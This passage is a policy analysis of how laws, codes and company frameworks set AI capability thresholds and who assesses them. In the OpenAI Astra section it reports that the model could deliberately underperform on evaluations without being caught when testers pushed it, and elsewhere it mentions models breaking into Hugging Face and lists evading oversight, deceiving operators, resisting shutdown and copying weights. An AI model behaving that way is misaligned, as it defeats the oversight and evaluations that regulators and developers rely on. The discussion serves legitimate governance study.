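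The clause on capability thresholds is nearly identical in all three texts. The main difference is that the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it handles those thresholds. New York also has the large developers fund a new office in its Department of Financial Services to implement the law. Davis Wright Tremaine describes the department's rulemaking authority as broad, so the department could perhaps demand more precise thresholds than California does.

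Lawyers disagree about how well the three state laws fit together. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes them as "substantially harmonized" and a national standard in practice, while Levi and colleagues see an emerging patchwork. The first description is more accurate for capability ratings, because a developer could use the same thresholds in all three states, but the laws differ on audits and deadlines.

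Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, as engrossed, the auditor checks whether a developer has complied with the law's requirements, including its own framework, but doesn't have to judge whether the framework is any good. In the laboratory example, the company with the 40% threshold should pass its audit. An audit would be much more useful for catching a company that found a 30% success rate and recorded it as 15%.

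### Risk tiers in the EU's code of practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of systemic-risk models to assess and reduce systemic risks. The code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary and accepted way for them to show that they comply.

Under the safety and security chapter of the EU Code of Practice, a company sorts its models into "systemic risk tiers" that it defines itself. It must do this for each systemic risk it identifies, and always for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. It must base the tiers on measurable capabilities, but can also consider other factors, such as a model's tendency to misbehave. At least one tier must be higher than the model has reached. The company also estimates when it expects to build a model that reaches a new tier, which gives the AI Office some warning.

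The EU code is stricter than the state laws in two ways. First, a signatory agrees to develop, release or use a model only if it judges the risks acceptable, and it must include a safety margin in that judgment. None of the state laws expressly prohibits a release that the developer's own framework would allow. Second, the signatory gives the AI Office its framework and a report on each model, so the office can compare competing companies' tiers and question an unusually lenient one.

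The code also requires companies to assign responsibility for these judgements. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists four responsibilities: overseeing risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring their management, and providing assurance. Separating the people who own a risk from those who check their work is a useful precaution, though both groups work for the same company.

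Developers now write one document for several of these regimes. OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May to explain how its practices fit California's law and the EU code. The framework's definition of "systemic" risks covers California's catastrophic risks as well as the EU's systemic risks. OpenAI keeps a separate Preparedness Framework, which it describes as the foundation of its approach and which includes practices the law does not require. Anthropic similarly has a compliance framework for California alongside its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy.

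Because of this split, a company that breaks a promise found only in its voluntary policy could argue in court that the promise was never part of the framework it had a legal duty to follow.

### How OpenAI rated Astra

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two capability levels, High and Critical, for biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. In 2026, for example, the company used the framework to rate its Astra model's cybersecurity capability.

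According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model is Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. A model is also Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets, given only a general goal.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI was concerned that Astra might have seen the answers in training, so it built another test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did much better on this test than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws. Experts then tested Astra against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It escaped the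 browser's protections and ran commands on the computer, and it found a way to give an ordinary user account full control of the operating system.

At OpenAI, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group reviews one report on a model's capabilities and another on its safeguards. The group assesses the remaining risk and recommends to the company's leaders whether the model is safe enough to release, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. The leaders decide, and a board committee oversees the process.

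OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires adequate safeguards before the release of a model rated High. A model rated Critical also needs them during development, because it could do damage while still inside the company.

OpenAI concluded on August 6 that it couldn't rule out a Critical rating for the model it later released as GPT-6 Astra, and announced this the next day. It isolated the model's testing environments, encrypted its weights, monitored its reasoning and paused any work on it that didn't meet the new security requirements. OpenAI confirmed the rating on September 1 and released the model on September 3, with tighter limits on its most advanced hacking abilities. The later GPT-6.2 Astra has the same rating, which the UK AI Security Institute considers consistent with its own test of both models on a simulated company network.

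This is a serious process, and OpenAI gave its model the most severe rating available and delayed it. But an outsider couldn't have worked out the rating from the published results. The expert tests that OpenAI described covered one browser and one operating system, but the threshold refers to "many" systems. OpenAI had to judge whether success against those two showed that the model could succeed against many others. It cautiously concluded that it did, but another company with the same results could have defended a rating of High.

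OpenAI also had to judge whether its safeguards were sufficient. In its tests of attempts to trick the model into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI relies on further layers of protection to catch the roughly one in twelve requests that Astra didn't refuse, and decided that the safeguards together reduced the risk enough.

A developer could also rate a model too low in good faith if the model chose, without being told to, to do badly on evaluations. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that when testers pushed Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on evaluations without being caught. OpenAI found this only under instruction, and Astra's high scores show that it didn't hide its hacking ability, but a later model could behave differently.

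Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on August 18 that OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework as its models approached the top threshold. It had good reason to, since the April 2025 version hadn't specified what safeguards a Critical model would need. That version required OpenAI to halt development of such a model until it had specified them. Whether OpenAI's partial pause satisfied that rule depends on whether Astra reached the threshold on August 6 or September 1 and on whether the new security controls counted as the missing safeguards, and OpenAI judged both questions itself.

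### Anthropic's biology thresholds

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy also ties safeguards to capabilities. It sets a lower threshold for help with known types of chemical and biological weapons, and a higher one for help with novel types. Like OpenAI, Anthropic has acted before it was certain, adding stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 because it couldn't rule out that the model needed them.

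By September 2026 Anthropic was treating Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached the lower threshold, according to its *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5*. In November it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher one. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), but doubted that Anthropic's tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability.

In February 2026, Anthropic also dropped a voluntary commitment from 2023 not to train more capable models unless it could guarantee in advance that its safeguards were adequate. The three state laws wouldn't necessarily prevent a similar change today, as long as the company published and justified it.

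### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026, weeks after SB 53 took effect, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model and the first it treated as High in cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken its own framework and therefore the law, in the first public test of whether SB 53 makes companies keep their promises. It argued that a High cyber rating required safeguards against the model itself acting harmfully, as well as against misuse by customers, and that OpenAI had released the model without them.

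OpenAI didn't claim to have put those safeguards in place. It replied that the framework required them only for a model that could also work autonomously for long periods, and that its evidence suggested GPT-5.3-Codex couldn't do this well enough. It had no definitive test of that ability and relied on indirect measures. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it would clarify it, but maintained that it had complied with the law.

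The parties mostly agreed on the facts of the release but disputed what the framework meant. OpenAI's reading has some logic, because a model that can't act for long without supervision has less opportunity to do harm on its own. But it is awkward for a company to find an ambiguity after its model has met the stated condition, and then resolve it in its own favour using a test it admits isn't definitive. If a company could always do this, the duty to comply would constrain it very little.

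A court could decide which reading was right, but only the Attorney General can bring the case. The Midas Project could do little more than complain to the Attorney General and the press. New York and Illinois also rule out private lawsuits.

### Should companies rate their own models?

The best argument for self-assessment is that the developer knows its model better than anyone else. It can test the model without safeguards, retrain it to bring out hidden abilities and compare it with earlier versions. It can also do this before release, when a rating is most useful. Outside evaluators usually have to negotiate for each of these forms of access.

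Letting developers rate their own models is also faster. OpenAI went from new test results to a provisional Critical rating within days, and a government agency that had to hear the company and issue a reasoned decision would have needed much longer. Companies can also add a threshold for a new danger without waiting for a legislature. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends the three state laws on related grounds, arguing that mandatory transparency is the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can.

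Developers have a financial incentive to underrate their own models, because a high capability rating may force them to delay a product, restrict its best features or pay for more security while competitors catch up. The California committee compared self-assessment to letting students grade their own exams. Astra shows that a company will sometimes give its own model a rating that could hurt its business, but it is one case, and the company was already under scrutiny because another of its models had broken into Hugging Face. A Critical rating also advertises how capable a model is, which may offset some of the harm to the company.

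Letting companies set the threshold is probably more harmful than letting them run the test. If the state set the threshold and companies did the testing, an outsider with access could rerun the test and show that a company was wrong. When the company also chooses the threshold, an outsider can at most show that it was inconsistent.

When companies publish their thresholds, researchers can compare them and criticise the weakest. But the state laws let developers withhold details to protect trade secrets, security or public safety. Some withholding is unavoidable, because a full account of how a model failed a bioweapons test could be dangerous.

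Under the engrossed Illinois bill, the developer must give its auditor the unredacted documents, which the public can't see, and publish a redacted copy of the audit report. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result. But the developer chooses and pays the auditor, so an auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends urgently looking for other ways to pay auditors, and waiting periods before people move between auditors and AI companies. It also recommends that auditors set their own criteria, which the Illinois audit lacks, instead of only checking against the company's.

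That proposal describes four levels of assurance. The lowest matches today's best practice, in which auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. Auditors could rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest level, and the two highest levels aren't yet feasible. An Illinois audit in 2028 will therefore probably be good at finding missing procedures and much worse at finding a rating that a company deliberately got wrong.

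The company's own staff are the people most likely to know about such a rating. California protects employees who report a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger to the public, but only if their job involves managing the risk of serious incidents. Legislators removed contractors from these protections in September 2025, even though companies often hire outside specialists to test their models. The engrossed Illinois bill has similar rules, while New York's final law has none of its own, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

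An employee who sees a manager change a test result has a clear violation to report. Setting a threshold far too high isn't a clear violation, because the company has the right to choose its threshold, so an employee who objects to it would have to show reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities posed a specific and substantial danger. That is hard to do before anything has gone wrong.

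## Capability triggers in United States federal bills

As of early December 2026, Congress hasn't passed any of the bills that would regulate frontier AI across the United States. The bills differ on who should decide which models to cover. Some would write a compute threshold into the statute. Another would leave the decision entirely to the Secretary of Commerce, who could base it on what models can do. The White House has its own system for designating models by their hacking ability under Executive Order 14409, which is in force but describes its review scheme as voluntary.

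The bills will expire if the current Congress doesn't pass them before it ends on January 3, 2027, and their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them.

### A definition that only Congress could change

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It covers AI systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The Secretary of Energy could propose a different definition, but it would take effect only if Congress approved it.

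The bill would set up a testing program in the Department of Energy and ban developers from deploying a covered system unless they met the program's obligations. ObjectSecurity, a security company, puts the penalty for violations at at least $1 million a day. The ban seems to depend on whether the developer cooperates, not on how the model performs. A developer that handed over everything the program required could apparently still release a model that did alarmingly well at designing weapons.

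The test results would mostly inform Congress. According to the text on congress.wiki, the program would help Congress assess whether AI systems could escape human control and would develop options for managing superintelligence, including nationalization. The Secretary would have 360 days to recommend a permanent framework.

This design would give developers a lot of certainty, because only Congress could change the threshold. It would also be very slow to update. Even the European Commission, which can change the AI Act's threshold without new legislation, hadn't done so after more than two years.

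### Letting the Secretary of Commerce choose

The *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), which Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives on June 25, takes nearly the opposite approach. Within 180 days of the bill becoming law, the Secretary of Commerce would have to issue regulations that set "capability or other thresholds". The Secretary would use these to identify models and developers that "could pose significant risks" to national security or public safety, and would designate them as covered.

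The bill tells the Secretary to give particular weight to whether a model can do, or might do, the things that developers would have to report:

- trying to evade human oversight, deceive its operators or resist being shut down
- trying to copy its own weights out of the company without permission
- substantially helping with cyberattacks on important software or infrastructure
- speeding up or automating AI research without being prompted to
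- helping people obtain or use chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons that they couldn't otherwise manage

Developers would also have to report thefts of model weights and near misses in which only luck prevented an incident. The Secretary could add to the list by regulation.

Unlike the EU's systemic-risk rules and SB 1047, Moran's bill could cover a small model that is dangerous only in biology. Its definition of AI is broad enough to include a model that only designs proteins, and the bill sets no compute minimum, so the Secretary could designate such a model solely because it is dangerous.

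But the words "or other" mean that the Secretary wouldn't have to use a capability-based trigger. A threshold of 10²⁶ operations would probably be lawful if the Secretary had considered the capabilities on the list and explained why compute was a reasonable way to identify them. A cautious official might well choose compute, because capability thresholds are hard to write in 180 days.

The bill is also unclear about how new models would be designated. If the regulations covered every model above a certain test score, a developer could test its own model to find out whether it was covered. If they listed models by name, the Secretary would have to issue a new regulation for each release, which usually takes months.

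Either way, the Secretary would need to know what undesignated models can do. A developer would have to report a dangerous capability within seven days of learning about it, but only if the Secretary had already designated its model. The Secretary could demand documents to check compliance, but a company the bill didn't yet cover could argue that it had nothing to comply with. The EU's AI Office has a similar problem with models whose status is uncertain.

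A mistaken designation would do limited damage because a designated developer's main duty would be to file reports. The government generally couldn't use a report to regulate the developer or as evidence against it, although it could use one to respond to a danger. The maximum fine is $2 million for each day of a violation, and the Secretary would have to offer the developer a hearing before any fine. The bill doesn't provide a similar hearing for a developer that objects to being designated.

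### FRONTIER's one-way threshold

The FRONTIER Act began as part of the Great American AI Act, a much longer discussion draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) covered that draft in June. Obernolte and Trahan introduced the shorter bill on July 23, and the House referred it to two committees the same day, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026).

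The July text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. It then sorts their developers by money, measured over the previous three years:

| | Revenue | Spending on AI development | Examples of duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large developer | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | Publish capability thresholds and a safety framework, and pay for a yearly audit |
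| Very large developer | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | The same, plus an assessment by a licensed outside organization |

The spending condition would change which companies have to set thresholds. Suppose a start-up has trained a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations, earned $60 million over three years and spent $1.5 billion on AI. It would be a large developer under FRONTIER but not in California, because its revenue is too low. A bank with $40 billion in annual revenue could train an equally large model for about $140 million in chip time, at the prices Heim and Koessler assumed. If the bank spent only $800 million on AI in three years, it would be a large developer in California but not under FRONTIER, even though its model might be as dangerous as the start-up's.

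A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security could raise the compute and money thresholds but not lower them. The aim would be to cover the models and developers that present catastrophic risk and leave out those that don't. The Under Secretary would have to review the thresholds at least every two years, and an increase couldn't take effect until 180 days after the final regulation was published.

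These instructions don't fit together very well. If models trained with 10²⁵ operations turned out to be dangerous, the Under Secretary would have good reason to lower the threshold but could only raise it. A lower threshold might also be needed because training keeps getting more efficient. By the first review, perhaps two years later, models well below the threshold might be as capable as earlier models above it.

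The restriction is defensible because a small company could plan a model below 10²⁶ operations knowing that no official could later extend the law to it. Congress might also trust an agency more to remove burdens than to impose them. But under the restriction, the law could miss a growing number of dangerous models until Congress amended it.

A model's capabilities matter only after a company is covered. As in the state laws, large developers would set their own thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. Unlike California's law, FRONTIER includes new help with a "cyber weapon" in its definition of catastrophic risk, even when a human carries out the attack.

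The July text is also narrower than the June draft because it requires the harm to come from a single incident. The draft had no such requirement, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains. Under the July text, ten separate cyberattacks that each did $200 million of damage wouldn't meet the bill's $1 billion threshold, even though the total damage would be $2 billion.

### Trahan's revision, MONITOR and SAFE

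Trahan later revised FRONTIER without Obernolte, who is not formally a sponsor of the new version. By the first week of December, the bill faced two serious competing proposals. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, announced the MONITOR Act on December 3 in a press release carried by Targeted News Service. The other proposal, the SAFE AI Act, is a discussion draft by Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican.

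*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three bills. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, so companies would still have to follow the thresholds they set under California's law. The paper focuses on what the regulator could do to a covered model and doesn't discuss how each bill defines "covered".

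The revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three and sets no binding federal safety standards. MONITOR would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Both bills rely on independent organizations to evaluate models.

SAFE would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies release them or use them internally, and would require models to meet government safety standards. The EU has left open whether its rules cover a powerful model that a company keeps to itself, and SAFE's testing before internal use would address that question directly.

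The biggest practical problem with SAFE may be its timetable. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most of the other measures would start after 18 months. At Epoch AI's estimated rate of progress, the compute needed for a given ability would fall about 30-fold in that time.

### Limiting how quickly capabilities grow

SAFE would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, require companies to specify and follow "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities". CAISI could instead limit the growth of inputs, such as training compute. This kind of rule is new, since the other laws and bills depend on how capable a model is, or on the compute or money behind it.

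CAISI could also require a company to keep a specified amount of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. The concern is that AI systems that build better AI systems could improve faster than anyone could test them.

A limit on capability growth would be harder to apply than an ordinary capability threshold, because the regulator would need a scale that stayed meaningful as models improved. Suppose a company may not let its best model's score on a fixed test rise by more than 10 percentage points in six months. A rise from 40% to 55% would break the limit. A rise from 88% to 96% wouldn't, even though the model would make only a third as many mistakes. Once the score reached 90%, no further improvement could break the limit. A measure without a maximum score might avoid this problem, and OpenAI's leaders have suggested one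 based on how well a model predicts text.

Developers would also have trouble planning around such a limit. They could test partly trained versions of a model and stop when its score got too high, but a new post-training method might suddenly raise the score. A limit on inputs would be much easier to follow. If CAISI allowed a company to double its training compute every six months, the company could work out its maximum in advance. But better algorithms could make its models improve much faster than that.

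Under the quoted wording, companies specify the bounds, which suggests that they might propose their own. If so, CAISI would have to decide whether the proposed bounds were strict enough, and it would need an agreed way to measure growth so that it could compare companies' proposals.

### When could the government stop a model?

The draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress shows that a law can cover many models and still let the government block very few of them. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) describes the bill as covering models above 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of FRONTIER's threshold, and quotes David Sacks's prediction that it would eventually reach most of Silicon Valley.

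Yet the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or doing more than $1 billion of damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model evading its developer's control, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) argued that the draft was much weaker than FRONTIER and might make blocking a dangerous model legally harder than it is now. Sacks and Hashim could both be right, because Sacks was criticizing which models the draft covered, while Hashim was criticizing what the government could do about them.

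FRONTIER's July version includes a similar power. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the bill, describes it as allowing the government to suspend a model's development or deployment. The government would probably have to find an "imminent catastrophic risk", which the bill defines as one that is "present or impending".

Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems* reports that a bipartisan House bill from July would let the Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown of an AI system it considered capable of causing "catastrophic harm". The bill's sponsors cited the incident in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face.

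| Proposal | Who evaluates the model | What would allow the government to stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Hawley–Blumenthal | Department of Energy program | The developer hasn't met its obligations |
| Moran | Mainly the developer, which reports to Commerce | No power to block a release |
| FRONTIER, July text | Licensed independent organizations, for very large developers | Probably an imminent catastrophic risk |
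| July "kill switch" bill | Homeland Security decides | The system is capable of catastrophic harm |
| Anthropic's draft | Independent evaluators registered with Commerce | A foreseeable, imminent risk above the damage or casualty threshold |
| MONITOR | Independent organizations | No release without approval |
| SAFE draft | Government evaluators | The model seems unacceptably dangerous |

The "kill switch" bill comes closest to using capability as the only test. Read literally, it could cover a model that is very good at hacking but well protected and used only by security researchers. Requiring an imminent risk would exclude that model, but it might also prevent the government from acting until shortly before the harm occurred. That delay is especially problematic if the developer plans to publish the model's weights.

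SAFE seems to combine the two approaches. Commerce could block a model it found unacceptably dangerous. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) also describes a separate emergency power for models that pose a "serious and immediate danger". MONITOR puts the burden on the developer, which would have to wait for an answer even if its model was harmless.

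### How the White House selects models

Executive Order 14409, described earlier, sets the official rule for selecting models for the White House's review process. The director of the National Security Agency designates models based on their results on classified tests of hacking ability, so a model that was dangerous only because it could help with biological weapons wouldn't qualify.

The review is officially voluntary. In *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models*, however, Hess (2026) noted in July that it was still unclear whether companies could really refuse, what would count as a frontier model and how the review would work.

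The process has since become more demanding. The White House's SI Force, which runs it, has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors. Hashim and colleagues say MONITOR's requirement for approval before release would in effect formalize what the administration already does. Developers may therefore face something close to a licensing system in practice, without a statute that defines which models need a licence or gives developers a way to appeal.

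Companies may cooperate partly because the government has other powers over them. In June, the Commerce Department required Anthropic to get export licences for its Mythos and Fable models after researchers found ways around their safeguards, according to *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026). Commerce did this by letter. Export-control law lets it use such letters to impose a licence requirement on a particular company's products without first writing a general rule. The government can therefore single out a model today, but the company may learn of the requirement only when the letter arrives.

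### The testing these bills depend on

All these proposals depend on someone being able to measure the relevant dangers, which takes staff as well as methods. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, published in June 2026 by the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, criticized a proposed federal framework, apparently a blueprint from OpenAI and not one of the bills. The Institute warned that mandatory pre-release testing would be only as strong as CAISI's ability to keep up with new models. The framework also relied on private assessors, an industry that would have to be built from scratch. The Institute suggested that government testing might be faster and more independent, since there are only about five frontier companies. It found liability for severe harms the hardest part to define, because the framework stated the principle without a workable standard.

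OpenAI doesn't appear to have replied publicly. The closest thing to a reply is a statement on FRONTIER by Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, an organization that promotes independent verification. In the statement, published by Capitol Releases, he argued that trying to write perfect rules won't work because AI is hard to measure and changes faster than the law. He wants independent verifiers to compete and to be accountable for real-world outcomes.

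A verifier needs a test that works, although competition might well produce better tests. Under FRONTIER's July text, each organization applying for a licence would propose its own benchmarks and methods. The Under Secretary would have to find every part of its plan adequate to keep catastrophic risk at an acceptable level, and to revoke the licence if the methods later became obsolete. If no applicant could show that its tests worked, the Under Secretary would have to reject every applicant or approve unproven methods.

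Verifiers would apply a standard that is especially hard to measure. FRONTIER treats the remaining risk as acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh it, given the likelihood and size of both. A model with a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $1 billion of damage has an expected loss of $1 million, which the benefits of almost any successful product would outweigh. If the same chance applied to a pandemic that cost $10 trillion, the expected loss would be $10 billion. A dangerous-capability evaluation might show that the model could help someone make a pathogen, but not whether the chance of a pandemic was 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000.

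## Proposals to set a legal threshold by benchmark score or perplexity

Under the FRONTIER Act's July text, each organization that applied for a licence to evaluate models would propose its own benchmarks. Legislators could instead set a threshold on a single measure of ability, as they now do with training compute. They could set it at the level the best models had reached a fixed time earlier, combine many benchmarks into one score, or use perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. In November 2026, OpenAI's leaders proposed using perplexity, though they want companies to agree on limits and haven't proposed a statute.

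### A line one year behind the leaders

The Frontier Model Forum counts a model as frontier if it outperforms every model that has been widely deployed for at least 12 months. *Frontier AI Auditing* counts a general-purpose model as frontier if its performance is "no more than a year behind the state-of-the-art".

These definitions usually give the same answer. Suppose the best model in January 2026 scores 150 on some scale, and a competitor releases one in April that scores 155. The first model is frontier under both definitions until April 2027. After that, it is more than a year behind, and it no longer beats every model that has been out for a year.

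If progress stalls, a new model that only equals the best older one is frontier under the auditing proposal but not under the Forum's definition. The Forum also compares models only with widely deployed ones, whereas "state-of-the-art" could include a model that a company keeps to itself. Outsiders couldn't work out where the threshold was if it depended on unpublished scores.

A one-year lag gives developers some warning. A company planning to release a model in June 2027 can look up the best public model of June 2026, and later releases by competitors won't change that comparison. Under the AI Act's test, a competitor could raise the threshold a week before the company's release. Even with the lag, the company would have to predict its own model's score.

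Because of this lag, a threshold might also cover far more developers than legislators expect. If freely available models catch up in less than a year, as Epoch AI found, a hobbyist who fine-tuned one could legally count as a frontier developer. A law would probably need to exempt small developers or also set a minimum amount of compute.

The gap in ability that a one-year lag represents also changes over time. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on its index began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024. A model a year behind the leaders therefore trailed them by more than it would have at the earlier pace.

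### How a composite index puts models and tests on one scale

Any comparison with the best models needs a way to rank a model that is excellent at programming but mediocre at science. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks into a single scale. It uses item response theory, which exam boards use to compare students who took different tests.

The method gives each model a capability, C, and each benchmark a difficulty, D, on the same scale. It also gives each benchmark a slope, a, which determines how sharply scores rise as models improve. In its standard form, the expected score is:

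expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a × (C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. The table shows what this means for two invented benchmarks with a slope of 0.1:

| Model's capability | Easier benchmark (difficulty 130) | Harder benchmark (difficulty 150) |
|---|---|---|
| 130 | 50% | 12% |
| 140 | 73% | 27% |
| 150 | 88% | 50% |
| 170 | 98% | 88% |

A model that scored 73% on the easier benchmark would therefore get 140, and one that scored 50% on the harder benchmark would get 150, even if they had no test in common.

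Nobody knows the difficulties or slopes beforehand, so a computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit a large grid of results, many of them missing. Models tested on both old and new benchmarks make it possible to place the two on the same scale. The results don't determine where zero is or how big a point is, so someone has to fix these by convention, for example by assigning scores to two well-known models.

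Hobbhahn and colleagues' proposed score for the EU requires results from the same benchmarks for every model. An index removes this requirement, so a regulator could replace a benchmark with a harder one once leading models scored near its maximum, without changing the legal threshold.

The index would also make it easier to write a limit on the growth of capabilities, like the one in the SAFE draft. On a single benchmark, a rise from 40% to 55% looks larger than a rise from 88% to 96%. With a slope of 0.1, the first is a gain of about 6 index points and the second about 12. The index has no maximum, so a company couldn't escape the limit by getting close to a perfect score.

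But adding new results can change old scores. Suppose the legal threshold is 150 and a model scores 149.5 in March. In June the regulator adds a harder benchmark, recalculates every score, and gets 151 for the same model. The developer now has extra duties even though it hasn't changed the model. Legislators could prevent this by freezing each model's score on a certain date, but then some scores would stay in force after they turned out to be wrong.

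A precise threshold would also suggest more accuracy than the index has. Epoch AI gave Google's Gemini 3 Pro a score of 153.99, with a confidence interval from 151.54 to 158.38. If the threshold were 155, the regulator couldn't be sure whether the model exceeded it.

A law would also have to specify whose index counted and which benchmarks every developer had to run. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains that the method can estimate a model's score from any subset of benchmarks. That is convenient for researchers, but a developer that could choose the subset would have a reason to submit the benchmarks on which its model scored lowest. Anthropic used its own version of the index, which includes internal benchmarks, when it evaluated Claude Mythos Preview.

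### How perplexity works

A language model reads text as tokens, and at each point gives a probability to every token that could come next. Perplexity measures how much probability it gave to the tokens that actually came next:

loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) ÷ N

perplexity = e^loss

Here N is the number of tokens in the test text, and each p is the probability the model assigned to the correct token. The loss is the average negative logarithm of these probabilities, measured in nats. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so the two always rank models in the same order.

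Suppose a text has four tokens and the model gives them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. The average loss is 1.386 nats and the perplexity is 4, so on average the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity is better. Even a small fall in loss, from 1.9 to 1.8 nats, lowers perplexity by almost 10%, from about 6.7 to 6.05.

Developers usually measure loss after pre-training, which consists largely of predicting text. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, argues that most of what modern AI can do comes from pre-training. He treats prediction as equivalent to compression, because a model that predicts a text well can store it in less space.

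A perplexity threshold avoids the biggest weakness of a compute threshold, because two models that predict text equally well get the same score however efficiently their developers trained them. Developers can also measure loss during a training run and use scaling laws to predict its final value, so they would know much earlier than with most benchmarks whether they were approaching the threshold.

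### Why the tokeniser and the text must be the same

A tokeniser is the software that splits text into tokens, and companies use different ones. Suppose two models are equally good at predicting a 1,000-character passage, with a total loss of 400 nats each. The first model's tokeniser splits the passage into 200 tokens, and the second's splits it into 250:

| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
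| Tokens | 200 | 250 |
| Loss per token | 2.0 nats | 1.6 nats |
| Perplexity | 7.4 | 5.0 |
| Loss per character | 0.4 nats | 0.4 nats |

If companies had agreed not to go below 1.8 nats per token, the second model would break the limit and the first wouldn't.

Tokeniser differences would complicate an agreement between OpenAI and Anthropic. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's tokeniser produces many more tokens per word, so a naive comparison would make Anthropic's models look closer to any limit. OpenAI employees replied that adjusting for this wasn't hard. They seem to be right, since measuring per character or byte instead of per token removes most of the difference.

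The choice of text is harder to correct for. *Paloma* (Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023) criticised the usual practice of reporting perplexity on one large body of text, because it hides how well a model predicts different kinds of writing. Its benchmark covers 546 domains. A model trained mostly on software could do very well on a test made of code and badly on one made of medical papers. The test text must also be kept out of the training data, because a model that has memorised it will predict it almost perfectly.

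OpenAI measures loss on code from its own codebase that it keeps out of training. Anthropic uses its own code, so only the rate at which loss falls can be compared between the two companies, not the losses themselves. Comparisons within one company also need care. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for changing its tokeniser between GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

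### The limits OpenAI proposed

Pachocki published OpenAI's losses on November 22. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 (a perplexity of 2.7), and models began solving open mathematical problems at about 0.76 (a perplexity of 2.1), according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" between about 0.70 and 0.68, but doesn't know what they will be.

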